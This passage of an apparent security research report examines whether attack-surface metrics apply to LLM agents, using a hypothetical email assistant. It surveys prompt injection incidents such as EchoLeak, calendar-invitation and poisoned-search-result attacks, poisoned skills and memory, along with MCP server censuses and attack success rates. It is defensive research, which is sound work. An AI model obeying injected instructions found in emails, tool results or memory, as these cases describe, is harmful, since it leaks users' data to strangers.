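| Tool descriptions | none | a description that made agents hand over keys |
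| Tool results | Alibaba Cloud | a web page passed to a coding assistant by a tool |
| Memory | none | false memories in ChatGPT |
| Messages between agents | none | a worm that spread between assistants by email |
| Supply chain | Amazon Q, Postmark, OpenClaw skills, Cline | a poisoned OpenClaw skill |

The copying of Claude is a case of model extraction. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries.

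These sources record no attacks in the wild through tool descriptions, memory or messages between agents. The worm is only partly an example of an attack through messages between agents, because it travelled through ordinary email. ATLAS also has no case of an attacker wearing down the person who approves an agent's actions, which Shen and colleagues list as a threat. This may change. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks on agents.

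Some common routes for attackers have little to do with the text a model reads. In two ATLAS incidents, attackers used other people's credentials to get into LLM services. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) describes how ordinary malware can also steal an agent's keys. A threat model limited to the context would not cover these cases.

Some attacks that use prompt injection also rely on ordinary software weaknesses. EchoLeak needed a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the Claude Code attack needed a gap in the agent's isolation. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 295 GitHub security advisories (public notices of flaws in open-source packages) that mentioned LLM components and dated from January 2025 to January 2026. The most common weaknesses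 were old ones, such as code injection (24 advisories) and unsafe loading of stored data (22). The study found no new type of coding weakness specific to LLM systems.

They also assigned 100 of the advisories to OWASP's categories for LLM applications. Supply chain applied to 44%, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. Some 37% of the advisories fell into more than one category. The high figure for supply chain may partly reflect the source, because a flaw in a shared package is a supply chain risk for everyone who builds on it.

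### Biases in the record

The number of ATLAS cases depends heavily on who submits them. MITRE (2021) counted 15 case studies in October 2021. When ATLAS accepted a case from the security company Trend Micro in 2025, the company put the total at 31. The July 2026 release has more than twice as many. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute more than 20 new cases to a project with 16 member organisations. The project also made it easier to submit cases. The increase is therefore poor evidence that attacks have doubled.

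ATLAS also omits important cases. Its July release has no case study of the malicious OpenClaw skills or the Cline package, although it includes all four OpenClaw demonstrations from the same few weeks. Its labels also need careful reading. Trend Micro calls its case a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE labels it an exercise. MITRE labels the Clearview case an "incident", although the people who gained access were researchers.

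Publicity and payments for reporting flaws give researchers reasons to study famous products. Based on their descriptions, 21 of the 46 exercises use indirect prompt injection. At least 13 of those target products of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and five come from one security blog, Embrace the Red. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams breaking AI agents in ten days in July 2026. A cluster like that can change the totals even if attackers' behavior stays the same.

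Companies reported attacks on their own products or services in only six of the 16 incidents, while security teams or government agencies reported most of the others. Some reports never become public. For example, MITRE (2024) set up a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised accounts of incidents. Victims may also not know they were attacked. Reddy and Gujral note that an EchoLeak victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

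Vulnerability identifiers (CVEs) cover these problems unevenly. EchoLeak received one even though customers had nothing to install. When researchers showed they could steal login tokens from desktop versions of Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT, Microsoft said the attack did not cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE, and Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational. Anyscale disputes a CVE for Ray, its software for running AI workloads, because it considers the lack of a login a design decision. Automated scans do not show disputed CVEs, and attackers exploited exposed Ray systems for at least seven months.

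GitHub's advisories cover packages, so flaws in a hosted assistant may never appear there. The advisories also have no field showing whether an LLM was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to search by keyword. Of the 295 advisories they found, 35 concerned packages unrelated to LLMs. A limitation of the OECD's monitor is that AI writes its explanation of why an event counts as an incident.

### Can frequencies serve as weights?

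Suppose the builder of the email assistant weighted each entry point by how often it appears in ATLAS. Of the 21 exercises with indirect prompt injection, five used email, five used web pages, three used documents and one used calendar invitations, so the inbox would get five times the weight of the calendar. If the builder counted only incidents, the inbox and calendar would both get zero, and the third-party tool server would get a positive weight because of the Postmark incident.

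Neither set of weights is sensible. An invitation and an email both let a stranger put text in the model's context, and the Gemini demonstration gives no reason to think the invitation is five times safer. Giving the inbox a weight of zero would be worse, because researchers have repeatedly shown that the attack works.

Converting these counts into rates would require knowing how many applications have each entry point, how often attackers try it and how often they succeed. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 applications read email and ten read calendars, five attacks through email and one through a calendar would give calendars the higher rate, one in ten compared with one in 200. The public records don't include the real figures. Even accurate rates would measure only likelihood, while the damage-effort ratio also depends on the harm an attacker could do.

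The records can still help a builder decide which entry points to include. One convincing demonstration is enough reason to list an entry point and keep it there, even without recorded incidents. The supply chain's prominence in both the attacks in the wild and the GitHub advisories also supports treating it as a high priority. But the records can't show whether the email assistant's tool server should count twice or ten times as much as its inbox.

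## Can the software metric be applied to an LLM application as it stands?

The Manadhata-Wing metric takes its weights from privilege and access rights, so an analyst can calculate a total for the email assistant even though incident records don't supply usable weights. But the total for the same code is either 14 or 24, depending on how the analyst interprets "access rights".

The assistant runs under the office worker's account, so each method gets the privilege value of an authenticated user, which is 3 in the mail-server study. In the separate count below, a method's access value is 1 if anyone can supply the text it reads, and 3 otherwise. In the shared count, every method has an access value of 1. As with the fraud classifier, these values are illustrative and cover only methods, while a full measurement would also include channels and data items.

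| Method of the email assistant | Separate count | Shared count |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's chat | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Reads the inbox | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Reads the calendar | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Retrieves shared documents | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Fetches web pages | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Sends email | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Reads and writes memory | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Calls the tool server | 3/3 = 1 | 3/1 = 3 |
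| Total | 14 | 24 |

In the separate count, each method's contribution depends on who supplies its input. Strangers can send emails and invitations and publish web pages, so the three methods that read them contribute 9 of the 14. Sending email contributes only 1, because only the user is supposed to request it.

But the model reads all its text in one context and can then request any tool. A stranger can use an email to request a document search, a note in memory or an outgoing message, and to influence what the assistant tells the user in the chat. David C advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. On that assumption, strangers can use all eight methods and the total is 24, even though the code is unchanged.

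### Listing entry points and tracing data

The metric assumes that an analyst can list entry points from the code. For C programs, Manadhata and colleagues did this by searching for calls to particular library functions. A similar search works for most of the email assistant, because a developer had to write code to open the mailbox, query the calendar and fetch web pages.

This approach fails when text instructions do what code would otherwise do. An agent skill, for example, is a folder containing a document of instructions, and sometimes scripts, which an agent follows using the privileges it already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces, and half showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands. A search for library functions would miss a capability that a skill describes only in English, so the researchers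 had a language model read each folder, though a different model might identify different capabilities.

Tool servers also make the metric harder to apply because their operators can change or withdraw them at any time. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, found that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements about 72 hours apart. The study compares the pace of these servers' release to that of a weekend project, so a commercial server like the email assistant's would probably last longer. The analyst would still have to date the inventory and repeat it.

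Indirect entry points are harder to find in an LLM application. In a web server, an analysis tool can in principle follow a password from the login function to the authentication module. In the email assistant, the model sits between the methods and may paraphrase a stranger's text or act on it without copying any of it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that normally passes search results to a tool that runs code. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit all results to an outside address first, so the agent calls a different tool and sends them there. The paper says that such attacks leave no trace in the data that the tool receives. This is not quite true of the example, because the attacker's address appears in the call, but it would be true of an email whose wording merely led the agent to choose one tool over another.

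NeuroTaint examines the log of a finished run. When it finds no copied or paraphrased content, it tests whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect text had been neutral. On 400 scenarios that its developers built, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real flows. However, a log records only one run, and the metric needs every method that outside data could reach.

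A more cautious approach is to assume that everything the model reads may influence everything it writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that gives each of the model's replies the labels of all the messages and tool declarations it received. This misses no flow, but the paper says it may be too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

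Under this cautious rule, every method in the email assistant that acts on the model's output is an indirect entry point for a stranger's text. An analyst who doesn't want to miss anything could therefore reasonably arrive at the shared count by applying Manadhata and Wing's definition.

### Access rights and effort

Access rights worked as a measure of effort in the mail servers because strangers had to pass a login check to reach most of the code. Manadhata and colleagues located that check and assumed that methods called before it were open to everyone and methods called after it required a login. A stranger without a password would need to find a flaw to get past the check.

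The email assistant runs only after its user has logged in, so under the mail-server rule all eight methods would get an access value of 3, and the total would be 8. A stranger's message would then count only as an untrusted data item, in a different part of the measurement.

Under another rule in the same study, a method counts once for each level of access at which someone can reach it, which raises the total. The five methods with an access value of 3 in the separate count would each keep their contribution of 1 and add a contribution of 3 for strangers, bringing the total to 29. An analyst can therefore justify a total of 8, 14, 24 or 29 for the same program.

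These totals differ so much because access rights describe who may call a method, and in the email assistant the immediate caller is always the model, acting for the user. Manadhata and Wing note that an attacker who gains a privilege also gains access to the methods that require it. Gaining a privilege in ordinary software usually takes a stolen password or a bug, but in the assistant an attacker may need only a paragraph that persuades the model.

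How persuasive an attacker's message must be depends partly on settings that the metric leaves out. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to decide whether to follow or block the links in a message. Each model judged 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it stressed efficiency. The metric would give both versions the same total because their entry points were the same.

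This experiment used ordinary phishing emails designed to deceive people, so it doesn't show how often injected instructions would succeed. With the security-first prompt, the 11 models let through an average of 7% of the phishing emails but also blocked 57% of the legitimate ones.

A builder can make access rights meaningful again by enforcing them outside the model. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. If ordinary code enforced this, a stranger's email could no longer trigger a document search or an outgoing message, and the separate count would describe the assistant better than the shared count. The assistant would also become less useful, since it could not answer a supplier's email without further authorisation from the user.

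### Open-ended input

Another assumption is that a channel's protocol limits what an attacker can send, though Manadhata and colleagues could not rank the protocols in their mail-server study and gave them all the same value.

The email assistant's channels have rules about format. A calendar invitation needs a valid date, for instance, but its title can contain free text, which was enough to carry out the attack on Gemini.

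The fraud classifier's operator could publish a strict grammar for scoring requests, in which the amount is a number with two decimal places and the country is one of a fixed list of codes. A parser, which checks input against a grammar, can then reject everything else before it reaches the rest of the system. This prevents a merchant from entering a command, though they can still enter a false country.

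*CBCL* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, summarises language-theoretic security, a body of research that treats such limits as a basis for secure design. A central observation of this research is that exploitable errors become more likely when an input language is too complex for its parser. No grammar of English can separate information from unauthorised instructions. For example, "Please send the March contract to our new address" may be a normal request from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

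Accepting an unlimited variety of inputs doesn't make the attack surface infinite, since the email assistant still has eight methods. Many ordinary programs also accept such variety. A mail server, for example, stores whatever text a message contains. Unlike a mail server, the email assistant chooses its next action according to what the message means, so one entry point accepts any instruction, and what that instruction can trigger depends on the model and its tools.

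Web browsers are a closer comparison, because they run programs supplied by the pages people visit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why browsers can do this more safely than agents. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and it can restrict what the script does. An agent often can't determine where an instruction came from, and training a model to give some instructions less authority works only some of the time. Open-ended input is therefore much less dangerous when a program reliably limits what the input can do.

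David C's argument that prompt injection differs from SQL injection concerns the same kind of limit. Visitors to a website can type anything into a form, but if the database command is kept separate from the data, an analyst can read the command and work out the worst it can do. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model has no such separation, so an analyst of the email assistant has to look for the worst outcome in its tools instead of at the entry point. No message from a stranger can delete the user's files if the assistant has no tool that can delete files. Adding a tool that runs shell commands under the user's account would greatly increase the possible damage, but it would raise the shared count only from 24 to 27, the same increase as connecting a second calendar.

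Builders can also restrict the text before the assistant reads it. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), a language model converts messages from outside agents into a fixed set of fields, and an ordinary program rejects any field or value not on the allowed list. An attacker may fool the converting model but still can't get a free-text instruction past the program. A false value in a permitted field could presumably get through, as it can in the fraud classifier. The method suits appointment requests better than general correspondence, because an assistant can't summarise a letter it has seen only as a few fields.

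The metric also needs a finite list of untrusted data items. The list had 140 entries for the Courier mail server and 126 for Cyrus. If the email assistant's inbox held 20,000 messages from strangers and each counted as 1, they would add 20,000 to the total, which would then mostly reflect the age of the mailbox. If stored web pages counted too, nobody could finish the list. Counting stores, such as the inbox and the document collection, instead of the items in them would solve this. The fraud classifier would need the same change, because its dispute reports also accumulate.

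### Adding up the contributions

Summing the methods' contributions is valid only if each contribution stays the same whatever other methods the system has. Suppose the builder split the email assistant into two unconnected programs, each with its own model. One reads the inbox, the calendar and web pages, and has a total of 9. The other handles the chat, shared documents, memory, outgoing email and the tool server. It never receives a stranger's text, so its total is 5. The two totals add up to 14, but if one model controls all eight methods, the shared count is 24.

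Manadhata and Wing saw that combining systems could cause problems and left the subject to future work. They proposed calling a combination safe if its measurement was no greater than the sum of its parts' measurements. Joining these two programs is unsafe by that test.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of its additions rather than their sum. In its example, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak data. This describes sources and outward routes well. The email assistant has three sources open to strangers and three outward routes, which makes nine combinations, and with no outward routes it would have none. The product rule is less accurate for additions in general, because a tool that only does arithmetic would add very little.

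Adding up the methods hides these combinations. The next table compares the full assistant with two smaller versions, assuming the chat window doesn't load images from the web.

| Version of the email assistant | Separate count | Shared count | Outward routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight methods | 14 | 24 | email, web requests, tool server |
| No calendar, shared documents or memory | 9 | 15 | email, web requests, tool server |
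| No outgoing email, web pages or tool server | 9 | 15 | none |

The two smaller versions have the same totals, but a stranger could use only one of them to send the user's emails to an outside address. As long as strangers can still reach the model, deleting any method lowers the shared count by 3. If email were the last outward route, removing it would stop data from leaving, but it would lower the total no more than removing the calendar would.

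An experiment with a similar score shows how misleading this can be. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, gave an agent a library of 100 tools for email, calendars and files. Each tool the agent could see added 0, 1 or 4 to the score, with 4 for actions that were irreversible, were visible to outsiders or transferred money. The agent was a simple program that always carried out an injected instruction if the necessary tool was available.

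| Tools the agent could see | Average score per step | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the task's keywords | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point in the task | 4.74 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.45 | 25% |
| Those needed next, with risky ones hidden until authorised | 0.34 | 0% |

Hiding 90 of the tools cut the score by 92% but did not stop any attacks. A much smaller reduction, from 0.45 to 0.34, stopped all the remaining attacks because it removed the tools the attacker wanted to use. The agent was deliberately a worst case, so the success rates are not forecasts for real models. Iyer and Babu also acknowledge that rating tools one at a time misses those that are dangerous only in combination. Path-based measures try to capture these combinations.

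### Behaviour that varies between runs

A language model can respond differently to the same request. The metric was designed for conventional programs, but Manadhata and Wing's formal model allows for this variation because it lets the same action lead to different states. Their theorem is about which attacks are possible, so it doesn't require a system to behave the same way every time.

Manadhata and colleagues' measurement procedure is harder to apply to an LLM application. They warned that watching a running server could miss some of its channels and files, but both mail servers opened all their channels as soon as they started. The email assistant, by contrast, might fetch three web pages in one run and none in the next. Dehghantanha lists non-determinism among the pitfalls of calculating security measures from an agent's logs. Removing randomness would help an analyst repeat a run,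 but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an attacker could still cause a prohibited action by changing the input.

*How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026), which describes testing at the security company Snyk, says that nobody can prove an agent free of vulnerabilities. It contrasts this with code, where a given vulnerability either exists or doesn't. The contrast is a little too sharp, because companies rarely prove that a large conventional program has no flaws either.

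Manadhata and Wing's assumption that every method has an exploitable flaw is pessimistic for ordinary software. It is more realistic for a method that feeds outside text to a language model, if David C is right that builders can't eliminate prompt injection. But the assumption doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need, so researchers measure attack success rates.

### Comparing the email assistant with the fraud classifier

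The fraud classifier's total was 6.75. Manadhata and Wing describe their sums as a ratio scale, meaning one system can have twice the measurement of another. If that is taken literally, the email assistant's attack surface would be about 2.1 times the classifier's in the separate count and 3.6 times in the shared count.

The metric's rules forbid this comparison, because the two systems do different work and face different attackers. The classifier scores payments for merchants with accounts, while the assistant handles one person's correspondence and receives messages from anyone.

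The numbers also have different meanings in the two systems. A privilege of 3 stands for an ordinary account in both, but one account can score payments and the other can read and send someone's email. Manadhata and Wing's method gives no way to decide which account's access is worse.

The totals also depend on how finely the analyst divides the code. The worked examples treat "receives scoring requests" as one method, but a real program might use ten functions for it. If each were an entry point with the same ratio, the classifier's total would rise from 6.75 to 15.75, above the assistant's 14. Analysts could avoid this by sharing a rule for what counts as a method, as Manadhata and colleagues did for their C programs, but a shared rule would not make the privileges or the attackers comparable.

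An analyst can compare how the methods depend on each other. A scoring request can't make the classifier fetch a different component from the registry, because fixed code decides when it fetches components. In the email assistant, however, text that arrives through one method can lead the model to use any of the others.

### Comparing two versions of the same assistant

The metric is still useful for its original purpose of comparing versions of one system. If one version has everything the other has and more, the ranking doesn't depend on the weights.

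If the builder releases a version without memory, the separate count falls from 14 to 13 and the shared count from 24 to 21. The new version is less exposed, as both counts indicate, because attacks that rely on planting a false note in memory are no longer possible. This holds only if the model, the system prompt and everything else stay the same.

The weights also matter when a release replaces one method with another. If the builder replaced the calendar with a shell-command tool available only to the user, the separate count would fall from 14 to 12 and the shared count would stay at 24, even though the new version would be far more dangerous.

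A restriction can also lower one count without changing the other. If the assistant read only emails from logged-in colleagues, the separate count would fall from 14 to 12, but the shared count would stay at 24, because strangers could still send invitations and publish web pages. The restriction might stop some attackers, but a determined one could send a calendar invitation instead.

The inventory step applies to LLM applications better than the arithmetic does. For each method, the analyst records what data enters or leaves, who controls that data, which privileges the method has and who can reach it. The builder can act on this list without calculating a total, for example by keeping invitations from strangers out of the model's context. Microsoft protected Windows Server 2003 from the Sasser and Zotob worms by restricting access in this way.

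## Can the tools and permissions of deployed agents be inventoried?

Testers and builders can list most of an agent's tools, but finding out what each tool is allowed to do and keeping the list current are harder. Testers can question the agent from outside, and builders can check its code and settings. Studies of public tool servers show what agents in general can connect to.

### Questioning the agent from outside

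A tester who can't see an agent's code can still ask the agent what it can do. Agent Interrogator, an open-source program that Michael Samson introduced in SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), automates this. It uses a language model to ask first about the agent's general capabilities and then about the specific tools behind each one.

Samson tested the program on three versions of a banking agent that its developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The first version had two banking tools. The second also had Gmail tools, provided through a tool server. The third had no tools, so any tools the program reported would be made up. Samson interrogated each version 20 times to allow for differences between runs.

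| Version of the agent | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Two banking tools | found each tool in 19 runs (95%) |
| Banking and Gmail tools | found the first nine tools in every run, but three later ones in only 75%, 55% and 45% of runs |
| No tools | reported no tools in any run |

SANS Institute adds that the program found the Gmail tools even though the agent's written prompts did not document them.

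In one run, the program missed both banking tools, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. A tester who had made only that run would have got the same result as for the agent without tools. Samson blames the lower detection rates for some Gmail tools on the limit of five iterations, which was too low for a long list. The program found the tool for replying to emails least often, so more than half of the runs missed a way to send data out.

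Combining several runs would help. If runs were independent, five combined would miss the reply tool only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). But counting the combined entries might overstate the number of tools, because the program sometimes recorded a tool twice or under a garbled name.

Agent Interrogator also does not question tools that are themselves agents. If the email assistant passed work to a second agent that could run shell commands, the program would list the second agent as one tool and miss its ability to run those commands.

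An agent can't report information its model doesn't have, either. The email assistant's model could describe its tool for sending email, but it would probably have no information about whether the chat window loads images from the web, which is how data got out in EchoLeak. The tests also provide little evidence about agents whose developers have told them to keep their tools secret.

### Building the list from inside

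Many software companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. An SBOM might show that an agent contains an email library, but not whether the agent is allowed to send an email without asking the user.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a machine-readable list that records an agent's tools and their permissions, its memory, the scope of its credentials, which actions need approval, and which events it logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in the list for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and Cline.

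They then compared AgentRiskBOM with three existing formats on 16 kinds of information, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14 and the SBOM scored 1. The AI-BOM and the ML-BOM, which describe AI models and their training data, scored 1.5 and 2. Most of the gap comes from the kinds of information chosen, since 13 of the 16 concern matters such as approval rules and memory, which the three older formats don't cover at all. Still, the comparison shows that a company can't rely on its existing lists to inventory its agents' tools and permissions.

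Dutta and Moharir also made 33 changes to the 13 lists, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval rule. Their program detected every change and identified its type. The result is modest because the program only has to compare two versions of a structured file. If the email assistant's builder added a tool and forgot to update the list, the program would miss the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations, and did not test it with attacks.

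The list is also used to calculate a risk score out of 100, using fixed rules and six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk level of its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, how long its memory lasts, and weaknesses in governance such as missing logs. The average score was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest at 71. The second input depends only on the most dangerous tool, so adding another equally dangerous one would not change it.

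As a check, Dutta and Moharir built a second score with different weights. The two scores ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But they gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", to only six of the 13 agents. Both scores use the same declarations, so even perfect agreement would not show that they reflect the danger from real attacks. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first.

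A builder can rely less on declarations by deriving the inventory from the code. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to work out which agents can call which tools and which tools can reach which resources. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines information from the code and settings with events recorded while the agent runs, and applies this to OpenClaw.

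The next table shows what each approach would probably reveal about the email assistant. The entries are illustrative.

| Fact about the email assistant | Questioning the agent | Declared list | Code analysis | Run-time records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can send email | usually | if declared | yes | once it sends one |
| Its account can also open a shared mailbox | unlikely | if declared | no, because the mail server decides this | once it opens the mailbox |
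| Its chat window loads images | unlikely | if declared | if the analysis includes the window | once an image loads |
| The tool server added a tool today | usually | no | no | if it records the tool list at each connection |
| A saved note came from a stranger's email | perhaps | no | no | if it logs the source of each note |

A builder needs both declarations, which are the best source for permissions the assistant has never used, and run-time records, which are the best source for changes since the builder wrote the list.

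### What public tool servers offer

The security company Rapid7 examined the tool definitions of the MCP servers it managed to run. The servers offered familiar functions such as file access, web requests and database queries. Arbitrary code execution was the rarest capability. Rapid7 considered most of the servers low-risk individually and saw the main danger in combinations. For example, an agent that can fetch web pages and write files could save an attacker's content on the user's system.

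Rapid7's post gives no sample size. How rare code execution appears also depends on how it is defined. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports that a scan on 28 April found 12,520 MCP services open to the internet. About 90 of them, or 0.7%, had tools with names like "run_command". But Censys put 687 services, or 5.5%, in a broader system control category that also includes managing processes. Among its detailed categories, only database access was larger.

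Censys inferred these categories from tool names without running the tools, and it suspected that at least one server was a decoy meant to attract attackers. Code execution may be more common in other kinds of add-on, such as the agent skills that Pandey and colleagues examined.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found that tools for taking actions, rather than perceiving or reasoning, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study relied on download data, which don't show how often agents called the tools.

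*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent census, collected 332,130 addresses of remote MCP servers to study advertising in tool results. On 12 November, 101,363 of them (31%) answered without a login and listed about 1.18 million tools in total. Another 159,724 required credentials, so the researchers, as outsiders, could not see their tools.

Another problem is that many of the servers people install on their own computers don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) drew 400 such servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it. Only 48.8% started and listed their tools, while 37.5% failed to start and 13.3% needed credentials. The working servers had a median of eight tools, but one had 300.

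Afsar also found that 58.8% of the tools had no safety annotations, which are optional labels that state, for example, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. Pouryousef and colleagues note that a client can't trust existing annotations either, because a malicious operator could label a destructive tool as harmless. An analyst can therefore copy a tool's name from the server but needs other evidence of what the tool can do.

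Samples of working servers can also be unrepresentative. Afsar's method started 66.7% of the servers in a hand-picked set of well-known ones, 18 percentage points more than in the random sample. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) began with 21,097 listings from nine registries but tried to start servers from only 7,222 of them, partly because it excluded remote services, copies of other projects and unavailable code.

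Internet scans are also incomplete. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that its scans may miss servers behind firewalls or in private networks. A scan might find the email assistant's tool server but would miss the assistant itself if it ran inside a company's network.

Some scans count agents and related software as well as tool servers. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running any of 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. They included more than 54,000 control panels for OpenClaw. These counts don't show how many of the systems an attacker could exploit.

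Attackers can compile inventories too. MCP servers publish machine-readable descriptions of their tools. *Exposed by Design* found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, though some of the 380 used keys instead. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes 14 days of logs from a small web server that ran no AI software. Someone had systematically searched it for MCP servers and the configuration files of AI assistants.

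### How the list goes out of date

An agent can gain tools without any change to its own code. For example, the company that runs the email assistant's tool server could add one. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Protocol* that MCP does not prohibit changes to tool descriptions after installation, and that MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Two common commands for launching local servers, npx and uvx, can also download the server again each time, so users may run new code without deciding to update.

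Counting tools would not reveal all such changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists many ways servers change, including some that leave the number of tools the same, such as replacing a tool, rewriting its description or making an optional input required.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how quickly entries in the official MCP registry change. Over 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and the description changed in 3.3%. If an agent uses ten typical servers whose entries change independently, the chance that at least one entry changes within 30 days is about 72%.

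The entries for three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the most frequently changed 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Publishers raised the number of tools stated in a description 248 times and lowered it 17 times.

These rates cover only the registry entries. Bharti did not observe the tool lists that running servers send, and warns that a server can change its tools while its entry stays the same.

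In Bharti's tests, rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past caught about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed, and it could not cover servers that had not yet joined the registry. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description (a short code calculated from the text) and rechecking the server whenever the hash changes. Periodic checks of the whole registry would cover new servers. A builder could apply the same method to the tool list the email assistant receives.

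An inventory that records only a server's version number can miss changes in how its tools respond. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Three changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers, which had allowed a range of versions for a shared library. The other four relied on outside services, and three of those four tools reported weather or air quality, which are supposed to change.

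The researchers did not identify any of the seven changes as an attack. A new weather reading does not let an agent do anything new, so counting changed responses overstates how often the inventory changes. But the three reinstalled tools show that two copies of a tool with the same version number can behave differently.

An agent's memory changes through ordinary use. Chu proposes a bill of materials for agents that includes the source of the system prompt and, optionally, a hash of the initial memory. For the email assistant, that hash would stop matching as soon as the assistant saved a note. The builder could recalculate it after every note, but it would show only that the memory had changed, not whether a stranger's email caused the change. To show that, the bill of materials would also need to list the source of each note.

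### Slower changes in a classical pipeline

The fraud classifier's inventory is easier to keep current, because its five methods change only when the payment company changes the code. New dispute reports and nightly retraining change its data and model file but add no methods.

The company can also calculate a hash of each model file. Dutta and Moharir describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed record of the data, model and software environment during training. The company could use such a tool to create a new record with each night's model. The email assistant's builder can't verify its model by hash if the provider keeps the weights secret, because users of such models have no access to a hash of the weights, as Chu notes.

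The classifier's pretrained component could change without warning if the system always loaded the latest version from the registry. The company can prevent this by checking one copy, storing it and loading only that copy. The email assistant's builder can do the same with a local tool server if the copy includes all its libraries, but not with a server that another company runs.

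## Can attack success rates stand in for attacker effort?

Attack success rates can stand in for one part of an attacker's effort, the work of getting the model to obey. Access rights don't measure that work when a stranger's text can lead the model to use any tool. The alternative is to attack the system many times and count the successes. Hofer and colleagues at Snyk use this method and compare it to cryptography, where "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack takes more computation.

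### From a rate to a number of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2% for emails sent to the email assistant, a stranger needs 50 attempts on average. The chance that at least one of 50 emails works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

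Using 1/*p* as the effort turns the damage-effort ratio into damage × *p*. This is the risk calculation behind Manadhata and Wing's sum, except that they assume a probability of 1 and here it is measured. Hofer and colleagues also multiply impact by likelihood, using measured success rates as the likelihood.

Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose an attack on the email assistant has a 4% chance of success per attempt on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of success within 50 attempts on a randomly chosen task falls from 64% to about 44%. The average number of attempts needed also stops being meaningful, since attacks on half of the tasks would never succeed.

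Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 30 attempts. The results would fit a test in which every attack failed in about a fifth of the scenarios and each attempt had a 23% chance of success in the rest.

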